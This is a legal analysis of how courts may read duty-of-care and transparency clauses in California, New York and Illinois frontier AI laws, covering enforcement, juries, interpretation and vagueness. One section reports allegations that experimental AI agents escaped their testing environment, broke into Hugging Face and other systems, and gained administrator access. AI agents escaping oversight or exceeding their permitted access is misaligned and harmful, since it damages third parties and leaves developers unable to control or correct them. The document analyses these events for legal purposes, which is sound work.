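# How courts are likely to read duty-of-care language in frontier AI laws

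## The laws, the disputed words and a running example

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. These laws, and the bills that came before them, use phrases such as "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "due care", which lawyers have argued over for generations in cases about cars, factories and medicines. The phrases describe a duty of care: an obligation to act with the caution the law requires towards people one might harm. Courts have not yet produced a body of rulings on what that means for a company that trains AI models, so any answer has to be a prediction based on the words of the statute, the court that would read them and how judges have interpreted similar words elsewhere.

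The broadest duty-of-care clauses are not in force, though summaries of these laws often leave this unclear. California's governor vetoed the first set in 2024, and New York removed the second set from its law in March 2026. The laws that survived mostly require a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it.

### Standards, thresholds and negligence

A traffic code can forbid driving above 65 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. The 65 mph limit is a bright-line threshold. It fixes the test in advance, and drivers can check their speed on the speedometer. The reasonable-speed rule is a standard, which states the test in general terms and leaves a judge or jury to decide afterwards whether the driver's speed was reasonable, given conditions such as fog or a wet road.

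Frontier AI laws tend to set a threshold for who must comply, and those with a duty of care also set a standard for what those companies owe. The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer can check its own records to see whether it meets that threshold, but nobody can look up whether it took "reasonable care".

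The computing threshold could become outdated quickly, though. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise it by January 2027 and every year after that. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year. The department must consider factors that roughly match the strengths of a bright-line rule: whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

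A legislature may leave a word open instead because its members cannot list every precaution that a model two years away will need, and because a company that has completed a fixed list of precautions has little legal reason to do more. An open word also lets a judge decide what the law requires using the facts of an actual case. Legislators who could never agree on which safety tests to require can all vote for "reasonable". The drawbacks are that a company may learn what the law required only after it has acted, and that officials get some freedom to choose whom to pursue.

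"Reasonable care" comes from negligence, the part of the law of civil wrongs that lets people recover money for harm caused by carelessness. It means the caution that a sensible person or firm in the same position would have taken. A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a contractor digs a trench across a pavement and leaves it unlit, and a pedestrian falls in at night and breaks a leg. The pedestrian has to show that the contractor owed passers-by some care (duty) and that a sensible contractor would have put up a lamp or a barrier (breach). The pedestrian also has to show that the missing lamp made the difference and that the fall was the sort of result a person could have foreseen (causation). The broken leg is the damage. An unhurt pedestrian would have no claim, however careless the contractor was.

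The damage element matters for AI because a statute can borrow the standard of care without requiring damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. New York's first text went further and attached penalties to the violation itself. In both states, the government could have sued over carelessness before a private claimant could have recovered anything.

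### The five texts

| Text | Main duty | Developers covered | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care against critical harm; no release at an unreasonable risk of it | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or doing very large fine-tuning of one | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for later violations | Attorney general | Never (vetoed) |
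| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers: a model over 10^26 operations and annual revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | Attorney general | 19 March 2026, on paper, for about eight days |
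| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 text | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Same as SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for company filings | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; annual outside audit | Same as SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

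The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill's main duties were in section 22603. Before training a model, a developer had to put in place cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety and security protocol. It also had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, a defined class of very large harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before releasing the model, the developer also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards.

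Subdivision (c) of the same section added a ban that does not mention care. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Although the wording is similar, a court would look at the developer's conduct under a reasonable-care clause and at the remaining danger under the ban. In theory, a firm could therefore do everything a sensible firm would do and still break the ban.

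New York's first text had a similar ban. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, listed it under "Strict Liability", which means liability without fault. That label is probably too strong. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a court will usually consider how burdensome it would have been to reduce the risk, which involves much of the same analysis as a negligence case.

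Section 22606 of SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. A developer could therefore have cited its competitors' practice as evidence in its favour, but a court could still have found against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will apply the list directly. The bill is still the most detailed of these drafts on what a duty of care for AI developers might contain.

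**SB 53.** Newsom signed the successor bill, from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025. A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. This document has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, among them the tests that would show a dangerous capability, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The company must also publish a report when it releases a model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. (Catastrophic risk is the statute's term for a foreseeable and material risk of mass injury or of more than $1 billion in damage, by certain listed routes.)

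Those operative sections don't require a developer to take reasonable care in building a model, or to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Language of that kind remains only in the findings, the statements of purpose at the head of the bill. In section 1(p) the Legislature declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding imposes no duty and carries no penalty, but a judge can use it as background when interpreting a clause that does impose a duty, and a claimant in an ordinary negligence case can use it to show that the state expected care from these companies.

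**The first RAISE Act.** New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Legislature, 2025) began as a law of the older kind. The first version did not use the phrase "reasonable care", but it required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. It also prohibited deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report, in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, that such obligations are "fundamentally different" from transparency rules, which only require a company to describe its risks.

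Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text, including its duty-of-care clauses, on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), she signed on the condition that lawmakers pass amendments they had already agreed with her. In her signing memorandum, she objected to the bill's broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer challenging similar words in court could quote that objection.

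**The rewritten RAISE Act.** On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that repealed the whole article and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. This removed the safeguards duty and the ban on deployment. The New York State Legislature's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's "due care" finding almost word for word and, like SB 53, leaves it outside the operative sections. New York also added a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and can consider further reporting and publication requirements.

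Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, **SB 315**, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026). The law follows the same template and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires. The version sent between the chambers, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, opens with definitions and has no findings, so it lacks the "due care" sentence.

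The drop in California's penalties is largest for the most expensive models. For a model at SB 1047's $100 million entry line, 10% and 30% of the computing cost come to $10 million and $30 million, the same figures as in New York's first text. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the computing cost, so a $1 billion training run would have exposed its developer to as much as $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation whatever the model cost, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The main penalty clauses in all three surviving laws cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold has some publication and reporting duties, but those clauses set no fine for breaching them.

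### Did New York's ban ever take effect?

By its own terms, the first RAISE text took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March, eight days later. One clause of that bill applied immediately and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

On paper, then, New York had a ban for about eight days on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is an inference from the dates, and the sources that discuss the point disagree. The tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists an entry into force on 19 March "with grace period", but then describes duties from the later text. Atleson said beforehand that he did not think anybody in state government was treating the date as real, and called the signed version a "placeholder". No enforcement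 action from those eight days is known. It would be a mistake to cite the ban as a rule that developers have operated under.

Commentators also mix up the two New York versions, even in otherwise careful summaries. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes an annual audit and a whistleblower section in the original act, but the print that Hochul signed contains neither. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still gave New York's harm threshold as 100 people, though the March rewrite had changed it to more than 50. Anyone working out what a New York court would do has to check which text a commentator is using.

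### What it means to follow one's own framework

Under a duty of care, a judge must ask what a sensible developer would have done. SB 53 instead requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the judge starts from what the developer wrote, which is closer to reading a contract. If a company committed in its framework to run a certain test before each release and then skipped it, the violation is easy to prove without expert testimony about industry practice.

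The weakness is that the company chooses its promises. If its framework is full of phrases like "appropriate mitigations", the standard is open-ended again. SB 1047 required a protocol precise enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, but SB 53 has no such requirement. New York's rewritten text requires a description "in detail", though Atleson doubts that this will change what companies write. A developer may also revise its framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

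The laws place some checks on this. The document must cover the ten subjects, it is public, and a misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation. In Illinois, an auditor will have to report each year on whether the company has substantially complied. None of these checks sets a minimum level of safety, which the duty-of-care clauses were meant to do.

The operative text still contains some general standards that courts will have to interpret, though they are narrower than a general duty of care. A risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count as catastrophic. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident can start when a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

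### Why the question stays open

Negligence law still applies even though the legislatures chose transparency. All three surviving statutes provide that their duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them. A person injured by a developer's carelessness can sue on the traditional four elements of negligence, and the court must then decide what reasonable care means for an AI company, whether or not any statute uses the phrase. The injured person cannot sue under the frontier statute itself in New York or Illinois, because both laws disclaim a private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can recover SB 53's civil penalty.

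New bills could also loosen or tighten the standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate proposal from the law that Pritzker signed, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness, roughly the conscious disregard of a serious risk, is much harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that had published both documents could therefore fail to take reasonable care, contribute to a disaster and still not be liable. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* uses the state laws' terms but defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Loss of control of a model would qualify by itself, whereas under the state laws it must cause death or bodily injury.

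Other suits do not depend on these statutes. California has already sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, over an event in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's platform, where people share AI models and related software. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by itself, taking actions on computers over many steps. OpenAI was testing these agents and meant them to stay inside its research environment, but they reached the public internet.

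The most detailed official account is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved coordinated action by hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that, during experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models. The state pleads all this on "information and belief", and no court has tested it yet.

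The state rejects the idea that the AI went rogue. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI was well aware that such models can often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks.

The complaint's opening account describes an intrusion into computer systems and mentions no deaths or injuries. It also says that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

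The state is the main source for OpenAI's position. According to the state, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public before the attack that such experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. The state complains that OpenAI has since answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

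The facts support some of the four elements of negligence better than others. Foreseeability looks like the state's strongest argument, because the state says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Breach depends on what a sensible developer would have done to contain and monitor the agents. Duty is less certain, since Hugging Face had no part in the experiment, and damage would depend on what the intrusion cost.

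The statutes fit the example awkwardly too. SB 53 was the only one of the three surviving laws in force that month. The bans that legislators dropped might not have helped much, because both made room for testing. The first RAISE text left evaluation out of its definition of deployment, and SB 1047 exempted "reasonable evaluation", so the parties would have argued over whether this evaluation was reasonable. SB 1047's separate duty to take reasonable care before training began had no such exemption, and a prosecutor would have wanted to use it. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, and a report of a critical safety incident must state whether internal use was involved. But the statute leaves the developer to describe, in its own framework,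 how it manages that risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The precautions SB 53 required of OpenAI therefore depend on what OpenAI had written in its framework.

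## Who sues, which court decides and how it reads a statute

How a court would read a duty-of-care clause depends partly on procedure. Whoever sues chooses which law to sue under and often which court to sue in. Those choices usually determine whether a judge or a jury applies a word such as "reasonable", and which rules of interpretation the judge follows.

### Who can bring a case

The three surviving frontier laws leave it to the state's attorney general to seek their main penalties. One official in each state therefore chooses which disputes about the law reach a judge. An attorney general who wants to win will probably sue over a missing report or a skipped test rather than argue about whether a risk was "material", so courts could go years without ruling on the vaguest terms.

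SB 53 lets some employees sue, and one of their cases might produce the first ruling on "catastrophic risk". The statute bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A judge in an employment dispute could therefore have to interpret the term, but only to decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

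Other claimants have to use more general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, claimants can use it to sue over violations of almost any other law. Private claimants can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages or penalties. The attorney general can also seek penalties. In its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

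Matching one maximum penalty under SB 53 would take 400 such violations, but a single case can involve far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

If a private group tried to borrow a breach of SB 53 in the same way, it would probably have the better argument on the text. The statute lets only the attorney general recover "a civil penalty described in this section" but doesn't mention injunctions. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers borrow a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. A developer would reply that the Legislature wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

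### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and quotes company leaders on the dangers of AI. The groups want a court to stop further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

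Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control.

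To sue under this law, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement that has applied to private claimants since 2004. The groups claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy instead of doing other work.

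The order they want is a bigger problem. A judge wouldn't have to make new law to order a company to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, because that is already illegal. But no statute forbids building a more capable model, and the claim that development is itself a public nuisance depends largely on harm that hasn't happened yet. California judges may also decline an unfair-competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy, as a freeze on the whole industry surely would. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports similar caution among lawyers about suing before a disaster. An order about containment and monitoring seems much more likely than a halt. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of 13 November.

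### Negligence suits and other states

People who have already suffered harm can sue for negligence or over a defective product. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In a separate case, a stalking victim sued OpenAI for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and unfair competition, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports. None of these cases involves a catastrophe, but they could produce the first appellate rulings on how much care an AI company owes and to whom.

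A California law known as AB 316 has given claimants some help since January 2026 by preventing defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Curl, 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*). A company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

State officials can also ask a court to apply ordinary negligence principles. Florida has asked for a judgment that OpenAI's conduct breached "its duty of care to Florida consumers", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Florida has also moved for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models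 are aligned with human values.

### Which court hears the case

Most of these cases belong in state court. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so an attorney general's case doesn't qualify on that ground. Nor does a Californian's negligence claim against OpenAI, because the company's principal place of business is in San Francisco, which makes it a citizen of California too. A claimant from elsewhere could sue in federal court.

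A state's highest court has final authority over what the state's statutes mean. That is the Supreme Court in California and Illinois, but the Court of Appeals in New York, where the "Supreme Court" is a trial court. A federal judge applying one of these laws has to follow the state's highest court or, if it hasn't ruled on the question, predict how it would rule.

A developer can get a federal judge to interpret the law before a state court does. It could sue to block enforcement on the ground that the statute is too vague or that federal law overrides it, and the judge would have to work out what the duty-of-care clause means before deciding whether it is valid. State courts wouldn't have to follow that interpretation, but it would probably influence them.

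### Judge or jury

In a negligence case for damages, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty, and the jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a case about escaped agents, jurors would hear experts disagree about containment and then decide what a sensible developer would have done. Jurors don't have to give reasons, and their verdict doesn't bind the next jury, so developers would learn less from it than from a judge's written decision on the same facts.

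In California, judges rather than juries decide unfair-competition cases, even when the government wants penalties. The leading decision is *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), in which officials accused a company of misleading homeowners about a mortgage payment programme and the company demanded a jury. California's constitution preserves the right to a jury as it stood in 1850, so the state's Supreme Court asked whether the claim was mainly "legal", the kind juries heard then, or "equitable", the kind judges heard. It decided that the claim was mainly equitable because the main remedies were injunctions and restitution, the judge had wide discretion over the penalty, and the Legislature had left the broad word "unfair" for judges to develop case by case.

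The court limited its decision to the unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, so whether SB 53 penalties require a jury remains open. The state could point out that SB 53 ties the penalty to the "severity of the violation", which sounds like a matter for a judge's discretion. But the only remedy in the statute's penalty section is money, with no injunction or restitution. Whether a company ran the tests it had promised is also a factual question, much like those juries decide in contract cases. On balance, a developer facing only an SB 53 claim would have a good chance of getting a jury.

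The attorney general could try to avoid the jury by pleading the SB 53 breach as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty per violation would be lower. Suing under both laws might work better, because California judges can usually try the equitable Unfair Competition Law claim first, and their findings could leave the jury little to decide.

Federal penalties may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house tribunal to impose penalties for securities fraud. The claim resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish, so the Seventh Amendment gave the defendant a right to a jury. If Congress created a federal AI regulator with power to fine developers for carelessness, those developers would cite *Jarkesy*.

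The Seventh Amendment's jury right doesn't apply in state proceedings, so *Jarkesy* doesn't settle the SB 53 question. *Jarkesy* also doesn't stop New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services from penalizing a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file or correct its disclosure statement. The law firm Wiley describes that power in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

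### How judges work out what the words mean

Judges start with the **plain meaning** of the text, using the statute's own definition where there is one. Curl shows that this can be awkward with SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model adds together the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning. For example, Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and might count as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the original run was large enough.

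A court would probably look for a reason to hold that the statute doesn't cover Airbnb. Airbnb could argue that adjusting someone else's model isn't "training" it. It could also cite the rule that courts may depart from a literal reading that produces an absurd result. The Legislature's finding that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier would help only partly, because Airbnb isn't small.

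When legislators use a common-law term, courts presume that they meant its established meaning. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal fraud statutes cover only material falsehoods, even though the statutes didn't mention materiality, because common-law fraud required it. SB 53 prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so a court would probably apply the usual test from fraud law and ask whether a reasonable person would have thought the statement important. If a bill required "reasonable care", courts would likewise use the meaning from negligence law. The presumption gives courts little help with "appropriate safeguards", which has no settled common-law meaning.

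A third rule limits a **catch-all phrase** to things like those listed before it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a ban on destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The lead opinion read "tangible object" to mean something used to record or preserve information, partly because the phrase follows "record" and "document".

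SB 1047 required cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, among other things, and then "other appropriate measures". A developer would have used the rule to argue that the phrase covered controls of the same kind, such as better monitoring, and did not require it to abandon the model. But the rule is only a guide, and the state would have answered that the clause covered any measure needed to prevent unreasonable risks.

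### What the deletion from the RAISE Act proves

Courts can also draw conclusions from words that legislators removed. New York's March 2026 rewrite removed the ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Suppose a developer releases a model in New York in 2027 after its own tests show that the model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer's published framework makes no promise that covers the case. Somebody then uses the model to make a weapon that injures people.

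If the attorney general argued that the release broke the RAISE Act because the risk was unreasonable, the developer should win that point. New York courts presume that legislators who change a statute's wording mean to change the law, and here they repealed the ban on unreasonably risky releases outright. A judge would be very reluctant to read that ban back into the duty to publish a framework.

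Injured people, by contrast, would sue for negligence. The rewritten act bars only private suits brought under the act itself, and its savings clause leaves the common law unchanged. Under SB 53's savings clause, the statute's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity is a reason to keep an open-ended duty out of a penalty statute, but it does not suggest that legislators wanted to excuse careless developers from paying for the harm they cause.

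The deletion therefore shows that the statute contains no such duty, but it proves very little about the common law. However, a savings clause preserves only a duty that already exists, and New York judges can be cautious about recognising one. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. A developer could cite that case and add that legislators had considered and dropped a broad duty for AI companies. The argument wouldn't be conclusive, but judges would consider it because they take public policy into account when deciding whether a duty exists.

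The rewrite also removed limits that had protected developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the earlier RAISE bill as narrower on liability than SB 53 because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under the current text, the test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. An attorney general could argue that this deletion was deliberate too and a looser causal link is now enough.

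The same reasoning is weaker in California because SB 53 is a separate bill from SB 1047, which the Legislature passed with its duty of care included. The governor's veto of SB 1047 is good evidence of what he thought, but much poorer evidence of what the Legislature wanted. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Since its main stated purpose is transparency, that requirement helps the state more in a dispute over a missing disclosure than in an argument for an unwritten duty of care.

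### Whether an agency's reading counts

Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and federal judges must now interpret the statute themselves, though they may find the agency's interpretation persuasive. The Court was interpreting a federal statute about federal agencies, so its decision doesn't govern how state courts treat state agencies.

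California courts follow *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the Legislature has given an agency power to make law on a subject, a court asks mainly whether the agency's rule is within that power and reasonably necessary. If the agency is only interpreting a statute, the court decides the meaning itself and weighs the agency's interpretation according to the care, consistency and expertise behind it. New York courts defer to agencies on questions that need specialised knowledge, but much less on questions purely about what words mean. Illinois courts give an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute substantial weight but are not bound by it.

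SB 53 gives agencies very little authority that a court would defer to. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that designate federal standards as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting duties. Curl writes that the Department of Technology can update the definition of a frontier model, but the statute only allows it to recommend changes to the Legislature. The attorney general can sue but has no express power to write rules. His office could still publish guidance on, for example, what makes a risk "material", as Curl urges for California's AI laws generally. Under *Yamaha*, a court would treat that guidance as an opinion, and perhaps as the opinion of a party to the case.

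New York's office has rulemaking power that would easily cover requiring a detailed report after an incident. If the office ordered developers to install a particular safeguard, they would have a strong argument that the act lets it regulate disclosure but not design.

In Illinois, the outside auditor's view of whether a company has followed its framework would be evidence in court, but it wouldn't carry the authority of a regulation.

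### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject at all, though as of early December 2026 it has not done so for frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't cancel any of those laws, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has fought each federal attempt since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That argument probably goes a little too far on agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. After *Loper Bright*, judges decide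 for themselves whether Congress did.

Congress could still pass a federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

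SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Whether negligence claims survive could depend on a few words in the federal act. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal law barred states from adding certain "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that it blocked a patient's negligence claim over a burst catheter. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the federal boating law barred a state "law or regulation" but had a clause preserving common-law liability, and the Court let a man sue the maker of the motor whose propeller had killed his wife.

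## Is the clause too vague to enforce?

A developer accused of breaking a duty-of-care clause can argue that no company could have known in advance what the clause required. If the court agrees, the clause is void for vagueness and the state cannot enforce it. The rule comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which protects companies as well as people. Businesses often make this argument against words like "reasonable" and usually lose. They do better when the disputed word has no legal history or the law affects speech.

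### The test and what makes it stricter

A statute is too vague if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held Chicago's ordinance against gang loitering invalid on the second ground, because it set no adequate standards for the police. Police could order a group to move on if it included a suspected gang member and stood in one place "with no apparent purpose", and they gave more than 89,000 such orders in three years. A developer could make a similar complaint if an attorney general sued one company and ignored three others with much the same safeguards.

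Courts apply the vagueness test more strictly to some laws than to others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that displayed pipes and rolling papers near books such as *Marijuana Grower's Guide*, sued, arguing that the wording was too vague. The Court upheld the ordinance. It said economic regulation gets a looser test, partly because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. The test is also looser for civil penalties, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe than under a criminal law. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can loosen it too. The most important factor is whether the law threatens a constitutional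 right such as free speech, in which case it has to be clearer.

California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE text would have done well on two of these factors, because they regulated large companies and carried civil penalties. But neither required the state to prove that the developer knew a risk was unreasonable. A developer would also argue that a $30 million penalty is not mild. Even in *Hoffman Estates*, where the top fine was $500 for each day of violation, the Court thought the ordinance's stigma might justify a relatively strict test. Rice calls the categories "blunt" in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) that civil laws should not get an easier test when their penalties can be worse than criminal ones, but no other justice joined that part of his opinion.

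The timing of the developer's argument also matters. A company that sues before anybody has enforced the law usually has to bring a facial challenge, which attacks the clause as a whole. Under *Hoffman Estates*, it must show that the clause is vague in every application, unless the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct. A company that waits for the state to sue can bring an as-applied challenge, which concerns only what that company did. But if its own conduct clearly broke the rule, it cannot win by arguing that the rule would be unclear for somebody else.

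### Why the Sherman Act survived and price laws did not

Between 1913 and 1921 the Supreme Court upheld one open-ended economic statute and struck down two others. It upheld the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law, which bans restraints of trade. The Court had recently read that ban to cover only undue restraints. A jury had convicted executives of a turpentine and rosin company under the Act, and they argued that this reading allowed a man to be imprisoned for honestly disagreeing with a jury about a matter of degree.

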